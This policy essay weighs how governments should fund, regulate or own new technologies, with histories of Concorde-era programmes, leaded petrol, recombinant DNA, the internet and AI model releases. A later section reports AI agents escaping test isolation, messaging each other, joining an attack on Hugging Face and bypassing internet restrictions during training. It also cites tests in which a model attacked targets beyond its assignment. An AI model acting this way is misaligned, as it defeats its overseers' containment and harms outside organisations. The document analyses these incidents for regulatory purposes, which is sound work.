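In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and Banks examined six American programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Linda Cohen told Michaud in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate Professor of Economics, UC Irvine* that only the satellites had been worth their cost. She also considered the solar programme a technical success, although it had not yet led to a large industry.

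Cohen considered the other four programmes failures because officials didn't change them once it seemed the technologies wouldn't work. Losing money alone didn't make them failures, since a government may reasonably pay to find out whether something works.

Her clearest example is the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which would be valuable if uranium were scarce. The Atomic Energy Commission had argued for the project by projecting a need for 1,000 reactors, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The case for it also depended on demand for electricity continuing to grow fast. By 1975 these assumptions no longer held, but the government kept trying to build Clinch River for another eight years. As the estimated cost rose, the government cut the smaller research projects that might have produced a better breeder.

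Clinch River had subcontractors all over the country, so many members of Congress had a reason to protect it. Researchers also had a reason to prefer large projects. Cohen said that funding doesn't last for people who stick to small ones, so researchers try to make a project big enough to be hard to stop.

Six programmes can't show how often governments make this mistake, and the book covers large commercial projects, where political pressure is likely to be strongest. Congress did stop funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain and France continued with theirs. Private firms also persist with failing projects, but they have to keep finding investors.

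### Can a government build in its own test?

A government can recreate parts of a market test by paying competing suppliers, paying fixed amounts only when they reach agreed milestones, and promising to buy a working product. Mingardi's argument allows for this, because he thinks public money has very different effects when organisations compete for it than when officials direct it from the top.

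NASA, the US space agency, tried all three with cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. In 2006 it chose two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, to develop spacecraft partly at their own expense. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise its share of the money, and NASA ended the agreement the next year after paying about $32 million. It then chose a third company, Orbital Sciences. NASA made failure to find investors a condition for stopping, whereas ministers had overlooked that failure with Concorde.

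NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million for development, and the companies together supplied more than half of the total cost. In 2008, before either had a working system, NASA promised to buy 12 deliveries from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX reached the International Space Station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would have cost the agency about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $300 million. The saving would be large even if NASA's estimate were far too high.

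NASA took a similar approach to carrying astronauts. The table combines contract figures and 2019 estimates of seat prices from NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) with the flight record in WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026).

| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price contract, 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
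| Estimated price per seat, 2019 | $90 million | $55 million |
| Certified to carry astronauts | Not yet | 2020 |
| Operational crew missions by late September 2026 | 0 | 12 |

NASA's evaluators scored Boeing's proposal higher in 2014. If the agency had chosen only one company, it might well have chosen Boeing, which has yet to complete an operational mission. Boeing has also had to pay most of its extra costs itself, and these passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. Crew Dragon now carries private astronauts as well, so NASA is no longer its only customer.

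The most serious problems appeared on Starliner's first flight with a crew, in June 2024. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* reports that five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station and helium was leaking from the propulsion system. NASA brought Starliner back without its crew. The two astronauts, who had expected a 10-day trip, spent 286 days in space and came home on a Crew Dragon.

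However, NASA is not entirely free to refuse Boeing's product. It wants two suppliers in case one has to stop flying, and SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon eventually. WUSF reports that NASA will pay about $359 million to fix Starliner and certify a new rocket for it. NASA also plans to buy more flights, which it announced in *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026), for a total of six crewed missions. A fixed price limits what a government pays under one contract, but a supplier the government needs can still ask for another contract.

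The method also suited the task. NASA knew exactly where it wanted the cargo and astronauts to go, and it employed engineers who could inspect the spacecraft. Milestones would have been harder to write for Japan's Fifth Generation project, since nobody knew what its users would want. Few customers can investigate a product as closely as NASA investigated Starliner.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of a lead compound stopped petrol from igniting too early, which let carmakers build more powerful and efficient engines. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol in February 1923, and by the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead. The product was a success by every measure available to the companies selling it.

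The danger to the workers who made the additive was obvious early on. In October 1924 five men died of lead poisoning after working at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. The companies suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. It examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But the committee had only about seven months, and it warned that longer use might cause harm that such a short study could not detect. Sales resumed in 1926.

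Drivers received all the benefit of the lead in gasoline and only a tiny part of the harm. If the lead saves a driver 2 cents a gallon and does 20 cents' worth of damage, spread evenly over a city of a million people, the driver bears one fifty-thousandth of a cent of that damage. A driver who considered only his own costs would buy leaded gasoline even if he were perfectly informed.

Almost everyone breathed exhaust from leaded petrol, which made the damage hard to recognise. Doctors compared patients with the average person, who had already absorbed lead. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist, argued that Americans typically carried about 100 times as much lead as they would in an unpolluted environment. Industry scientists had treated those levels as natural.

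Unleaded petrol became widely available in the United States in the mid-1970s, at first mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as lead use declined, which was strong evidence that petrol had been a major source. By then researchers had also linked poorer scores on children's intelligence tests to lead levels too low to have worried doctors before. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

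### What a regulator can learn from sales

Leaded petrol harmed people other than the buyer, and the harm took years to appear. Either problem can occur without the other. The table separates both from harms that buyers notice and from rare disasters.

| Kind of harm | What sales reveal | What else a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers notice it soon | Complaints, returns and lost customers | Access to the seller's records |
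| It falls on other people | Little, since buyers may be satisfied | Measurements among people who did not buy |
| It appears slowly | Little until many people have been exposed | Long studies that include less exposed people |
| It is a rare disaster | Usually a good record | Tests of parts under stress, reports of near misses, and analysis of how the system could fail |

The noise gave Concorde's passengers no reason to stop flying, but people living near airports objected, and the operator of New York's Kennedy Airport banned the aircraft until the airlines challenged the ban in court. A company selling an AI system may likewise not learn from its customers about harm to other people. Customers will soon complain if the system writes programs that don't run, but a customer who uses it to write convincing fraudulent emails has no reason to complain.

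Cigarettes harm the people who buy them, so in principle the market could have discouraged smoking. But lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and sales kept rising in the meantime. The most influential early evidence came in 1950, when researchers in Britain and the United States asked hospital patients with and without lung cancer how much they had smoked.

Rare disasters are difficult to rule out even with an excellent record. NASA asked for spacecraft with at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. If Crew Dragon exactly met that standard, its first 12 operational missions had a 96% chance of all being safe. If it was nearly three times as dangerous, with a 1 in 100 risk, the chance was still 89%. NASA would need about 800 safe missions in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 270, so it has to rely mainly on tests and engineering analysis.

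Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident. In July 2000 a tyre burst as an Air France Concorde took off from Paris, and debris ruptured a fuel tank. The crash killed 113 people. Owen's history, prepared for a 1998 seminar, had mentioned an earlier burst tyre on take-off that led to wing damage. Incidents like that appear in maintenance records long before they affect ticket sales.

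Sales therefore provide good information about demand, prices, actual uses and common failures, most of which a regulator would struggle to predict from a laboratory test. But the seller receives this information first and may have reasons to keep it private, so governments often require firms to share it. American carmakers, for instance, must report a defect to the safety regulator within five working days of identifying it.

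Somebody has to pay for separate testing to detect slow harms, rare disasters and harms to people other than the buyer. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 asked for further research at public expense. Congress did not provide the money, and for the next four decades the companies that profited from lead paid for most of the research on whether it was safe.

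## Should governments set rules before or after applications reach the market?

Leaded petrol would have been easiest to ban in 1923, when few filling stations sold it, but the best evidence against it took decades to collect. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments often face this dilemma. Early on, they can change a technology cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

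Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted governments to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. That usually means many small units instead of a few huge ones, low fixed costs, and alternatives that stay available. He also distrusted reliance on a few experts. The work of Robert Kehoe, the foremost authority on lead in the 1930s, for example, resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling mainly criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the people a technology would affect or how to give them any influence.

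The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new engine may still produce familiar pollutants, so a regulator can predict much of the harm. Nuclear power stations and airliners can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but they have few operators to supervise and almost everyone accepts strict safety rules. The hardest cases include harms nobody knew were possible, such as the damage refrigerants did to the ozone layer, and technologies whose effects depend on how people respond to them. The article also lists artificial intelligence among technologies so loosely defined that a single rule may cover too much or too little.

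### Safety rules or lawsuits?

Instead of setting safety rules in advance, a government can let firms go ahead and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that help to decide between the two:

- **Knowledge:** If firms understand the risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to them.
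- **Ability to pay:** If the harm could exceed everything a firm owns, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.
- **Chance of a lawsuit:** Liability also works badly if victims can't tell who harmed them, or if the harm takes decades to appear.
- **Administrative cost:** Courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check firms that may never hurt anyone.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its developer could remove the risk for $200 million a year. The expected damage is $500 million a year, so removing the risk is worth the money. But if the developer has only $10 billion, its expected liability is $100 million a year, and it saves money by taking the risk. If victims have only an even chance of winning in court, the expected liability falls to $50 million.

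AI developers usually know more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability, but rules in advance may be needed because the largest possible harms could exceed what any developer can pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better, because each can partly make up for the other's weaknesses.

### A model that favours slow adoption

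In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", after which it does damage in every industry that uses it. Only some industries can then switch back.

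An industry should switch when its extra output now is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

On the left, *Q*ₒ is the industry's output with the old technology and α*Q*ₙ is its output with the new one. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance of getting stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck industry, which gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage of δ*Q*ₙ, more than the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − *g*, where ρ is the discount rate, converts a loss that grows at rate *g* each year into its value today.

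Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, this probability starts at 20% and would fall to about 8% after 20 safe years. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows. The industries with the least potential for damage should therefore switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow at an increasing rate.

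Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The table applies the formula to one industry, using the example's numbers. A disaster would do damage worth three times the industry's output, but the firm would bear only a third of that damage.

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year when switching is best for society | 35 | 48 |
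| Year when the firm switches | 18 | 9 |

Society should wait longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities, which makes it worse to be stuck with. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster improvement instead justifies earlier adoption.

A tax equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores would make it wait. In year 20, with the slower-improving technology, switching would raise the firm's output by about 13%, but the tax would equal about 34% of its output before the switch. To set such a tax, however, officials would need to know the likely damage in each industry. A single tax on all industries delays adoption without changing the order in which they adopt, so a dangerous industry whose firms bear little of the damage may still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could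 instead temporarily ban the most dangerous uses and leave the rest alone.

In the model, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower rate of improvement and almost 60 at the higher one. These figures aren't a reliable timetable for AI. The 20% starting probability is twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and nobody has measured the chance of getting stuck. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do.

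### What if people learn only by using the technology?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods, and the more people use a harmful technology in the first, the more likely they are to discover the harm then.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, and a harmful technology also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The probability that it is harmful is μ. If adoption is reversible, adopting fully in the first period reveals the answer, and society continues only if the technology is safe. The expected value is

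*b* − μ*d* + β(1 − μ)*b*,

where β is the weight given to the second period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*). Without any learning, μ would have to be below *b*/*d*.

For example, suppose *b* is $10 billion, *d* is $30 billion, μ is 35% and both periods count equally. Adoption then has an expected loss of $0.5 billion a period, so a government that expected to learn nothing would refuse it. The table shows how learning through use changes the total expected value.

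| Adoption in the first period | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 46% | $2.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Full | $6.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |

If society can abandon the technology later, it should try the technology everywhere, because the information is worth risking one bad period. If it can't, partial adoption is best, because society still learns something about the danger while limiting how much of the economy could be stuck with a harmful technology.

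Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without releasing the technology. It works well for medicines and building materials, because tests are a good guide to how they behave in use. It works less well when people change what they do in response to the technology. A laboratory test would probably not show how students' motivation changes once everyone can get an essay written by AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans recommends more small experiments rather than a pause in AI development.

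The two models are largely compatible because they apply to different harms. Before selling a system, developers can test whether it can break into a computer network, so there is little to gain from releasing it to find out. But its effects on schools or friendships may appear only once people use it, and a small trial would miss some of them.

In a separate paper, Gans finds that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, work better than prior restrictions in many situations. But liability may also discourage innovation. His paper on adoption cites a study which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

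### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked other scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could safely resume.

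They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. NIH turned this into detailed guidelines that required both physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment, which meant using weakened organisms that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

The guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976 and applied to NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to follow them too (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private firms did not have to follow them, though many volunteered to. Congress considered bills to cover industry but passed none.

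Some local governments acted on their own. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT paused some experiments at the city council's request while a board of citizens studied the risks. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the council then let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's.

NIH relaxed its guidelines as researchers gained experience and the feared disasters did not happen. The rules did not stop the technology from reaching the market. Genentech, founded in 1976, helped produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

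This is a fairly good example of governing a technology early, but it had unusual advantages. There were few researchers, they knew one another, and most depended on public money, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also warns against reading too much into the good outcome. The precautions may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or everyone may have been lucky.

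### The commercial internet

The US government took nearly the opposite approach to the internet. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple and predictable.

The government did set some rules for the internet. In 1996 Congress made an important legal choice when it protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 1998 it temporarily barred new taxes on internet access and passed a law to protect children's personal data. But it mostly left adults' privacy to the companies that collected their data.

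Online shopping grew from less than 1% of American retail sales in 1999 to about 16% in 2024, and American firms came to dominate many internet services. Self-regulation of privacy went less well. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only 20% of a random sample of commercial websites that collected personal data at least partly followed four basic privacy practices. The commission asked Congress for a law but did not get one, and California passed its own in 2018.

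*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) compares the hands-off policy toward the internet favorably with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an attempt to regulate home taping in advance that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. *Good governance as a response to discontents* objects that people who cite the internet as a model for AI policy tend to leave out surveillance and unequal access. Both points are fair. The internet's growth does not show that privacy rules would have prevented it, and connections were becoming faster and cheaper anyway.

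The government had also given up its easiest means of control when the National Science Foundation closed its network in 1995. Until then it could set conditions on the network's use, as NIH did with its grants, but afterwards it needed legislation.

### How AI developers have released their models

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when a model is safe to release. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version of its language model GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the larger versions because people might use them to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions while watching for misuse. It published the last of these, the full model, in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics complained that the delay created publicity and kept other researchers from checking OpenAI's claims.

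In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service. A developer can change an online service or cut off a customer, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. In Collingridge's terms, an online service makes mistakes easier to correct.

ChatGPT was a much larger experiment. OpenAI called it a research preview and made it free in order to learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users. It reached 100 million users within two months, and OpenAI could not easily have reversed its effects. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to undo the spread of language models even if they turn out to harm learning.

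By 2026 the main reason for restricting a model's release was its ability to attack computer systems. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for immediate public release. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

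The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026). This is the kind of lab learning Gans describes, and it gave officials useful evidence about a danger without anyone being harmed first.

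### When the harm comes before the product

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 did not involve customers. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

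The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused much of its other work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026).

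A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would come too late for incidents like these. The table shows how early in development the main laws begin to apply.

| Law | What it requires | Treatment of training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general rule | Duties begin when a system goes on the market or into service | Exempt, except for tests in real-world conditions |
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment, security and reporting of serious incidents | Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold |
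| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports do not depend on a sale |

The European exception for real-world tests may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant the test to stay isolated. The stricter rules for general-purpose models begin earlier, but they bind developers that put models on the European market, so a developer that used a model only internally might avoid them.

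California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, but it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. An attack that injured nobody could easily fall outside this definition. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training a model.

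Ordinary law still applies, whatever stage a model has reached. Hugging Face could sue. By Shavell's criteria, liability should work fairly well here because the victim knows who attacked it and OpenAI can afford to pay. Liability would work much less well if an agent damaged thousands of businesses that could not trace the attack, or caused more harm than its developer could pay for.

### Permission by default or approval before release

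Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the best-known advocates of "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock describe this as enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards, without requiring developers to get approval first. In the R Street article, Thierer argues, much as Hayek did, that competition among many firms reveals which ideas work. An official who has to approve each idea in advance must decide without that information.

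People notice the harm from a bad product more easily than the loss of a good one that never appeared. Nuclear power is the usual example. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation of it probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned more fossil fuel. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010, while the worst civilian nuclear accident, at Chernobyl, will cause about 4,000 over many years. Rules made in advance can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because large companies can afford lawyers to deal with the rules.

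The coal figures also support regulation after the fact. Coal caused an estimated 23,600 deaths in 2004, and tighter pollution controls later reduced that number. But many people died before those controls arrived, and Thierer's approach allows such delays for the sake of experimentation. These delays are easier to defend when the harm is limited and governments can correct it later.

Advocates of approval before release often want something like the US system for medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve some algorithms before they reached the market. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer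 held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

The argument for requiring approval before release is even stronger for AI if a mistake could be both enormous and permanent, because neither lawsuits nor a firm's own caution would then be enough. A developer that waits on its own also loses ground to its rivals, whereas an approval rule would apply to them too.

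Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter drug rules had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, though other economists disputed how much of the fall was due to the rules. Drug companies also seek approval to treat particular illnesses, whereas a language model has thousands of uses, and an agency could not test them all. It could more realistically test for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and the British results for Astra suggest this is possible.

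Winter and Bullock raise a different objection, that developers in authoritarian countries would keep working while democracies waited. They also point out that advanced AI might prevent disasters such as pandemics, so delay is not always the cautious choice.

Approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test. The NIH guidelines are a better model for that problem because they governed experiments rather than products. A similar rule for AI could require strict isolation for tests of dangerous abilities and relax that requirement as evidence accumulated. But NIH could enforce its guidelines through its grants, and frontier AI developers pay for their training with private money. A binding rule would therefore probably need legislation. Congress failed to pass such legislation for private DNA research in the 1970s. In September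 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026).

Winter and Bullock would avoid strict rules for now but have governments spend heavily on preparing for them, by hiring experts, setting up secure places to test models and requiring developers to share information. They argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will act too late or regulate badly. Their plan is attractive because most of it would be useful even if AI turns out not to be very dangerous. But it relies on governments acting once the danger is clear, and Collingridge argued that by then businesses and voters may have strong reasons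 to resist regulation.

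## Should the state own or run AI development?

Safety rules limit what a firm may do, but the firm still chooses what to build. Some politicians and researchers want the US government to make more of those choices, by buying into AI firms, taking them over or running its own project. Others want governments to share such a project with their allies.

### The range of options

The table lists seven arrangements, roughly in order of how much control they give the state.

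| Option | What the government could decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | What it buys, on terms the firm accepts | Military purchases of AI services |
| Compulsory orders | Whose orders a firm fills first, and what it must report | Defense Production Act, 1950 |
| Public shareholdings | Very little with a small stake, but major decisions with half the votes or a veto | Intel (about 10%), U.S. Steel (a veto) |
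| Soft nationalisation | Who may use a model, and when the firm may release it | Restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, 2026 |
| Nationalisation | Goals, budgets and managers | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 |
| One national project | All of that, and which single line of development to follow | Manhattan Project |
| A project shared among allies | The same, but jointly with other governments | F-35 fighter aircraft |

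A contract gives the government only what the firm agrees to sell. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The Defense Production Act lets the president make firms accept defence orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the government demand information. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

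A government can acquire a share of a company's income and control over its decisions separately. With 5% of the shares, it would receive 5% of any dividends but could decide almost nothing. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass its own. A "golden share", like the one the US government holds in U.S. Steel, gives it a veto over certain decisions without a large part of the profits.

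Soft nationalisation usually combines several of these tools. In 2026 officials temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because they believed users could bypass its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned them. Anthropic said the problem was limited, and officials published no evidence. The Cairo Review points out that nobody had settled who had authority to make such a decision. An executive order that June gave the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release, but only if developers volunteered them.

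The Cairo Review expects the United States to keep adding controls of this kind and to consider a full takeover only in a crisis. A crisis might begin with a plainly dangerous model, a Chinese breakthrough, or a major advance that officials learned about too late. It might also begin if the armed forces came to depend on a model whose owner could refuse them.

A US president probably could not take over an AI firm without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation, so taking over an AI company worth $1 trillion would cost about five times what the federal government spends on R&D in a year.

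### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The fullest American precedent for state control of a technology is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It moved the Manhattan Project's bomb plants and laboratories from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over at the start of 1947.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's bomb material and nearly every plant that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their material. The Act also made information about these subjects secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if that person was a private researcher who had never worked for the government. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

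As they had during the war, contractors did much of the work. General Electric ran the Hanford reactors, for example, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

The Act also cut Britain and Canada off from American nuclear secrets, although both had contributed to the wartime project. Britain responded by starting its own weapons programme and tested a bomb in 1952.

### Why Congress loosened the monopoly

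The law suited nuclear weapons, which had only one buyer, much better than it suited nuclear power. It barred power companies from owning reactors or their fuel, and it kept most of their engineers from reading the research.

By 1954 the case for such strict control had weakened. The Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so secrecy no longer protected a monopoly. American officials also worried that other countries would be first to sell reactors abroad. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology, and in June 1954 the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid.

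Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that August. The act let private companies own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and get clearance to see secret data. It also let the government share more with its allies. Weapons remained a state monopoly, and the government kept ownership of reactor fuel until 1964.

Opening the industry did not immediately create a market. Companies feared that one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability to $560 million, with the government covering $500 million of it.

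The 1954 Act also made the AEC responsible for promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics argued that the promotional role weakened the AEC's regulation, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The same conflict could arise if a government owned half of an AI company and also had to decide whether the company's models were safe.

The nuclear precedent is a poor guide to AI in one respect. Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly before a civilian industry existed, whereas AI firms already have hundreds of millions of customers.

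### A Manhattan Project in name

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. Despite the name, private firms would have carried out the work and kept their existing owners, so the plan belongs near the top of the table above, among the options with the least state control.

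### Sanders, Trump and public shares

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI firms. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sanders also wanted the government to be able to block decisions that could harm the public.

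Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI firms. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He spoke mostly about sharing the wealth and making AI more popular, and did not endorse Sanders's figure of 50%.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Altman proposed that leading firms give the government 5% of their equity. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House.

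Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, and *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) repeats that figure while criticising the plan. An annual payout of 3% would give each American about $620. But shares pay dividends only when companies choose to distribute profits, and Lichtenberg cites OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The fund could sell shares to raise money, but it would then lose the votes that Sanders wants it to use.

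Sanders compares his plan with the public funds of Norway and Alaska. Norway's fund invests oil wealth in thousands of foreign companies and may hold no more than 10% of the votes in any one. It spreads risk and avoids control, while Sanders's fund would concentrate risk in one industry to gain control.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) responds to a proposal by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett to nationalise parts of the industry. He would rather have the state act as a referee and set up places to test new tools.

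### Taking over firms that fail

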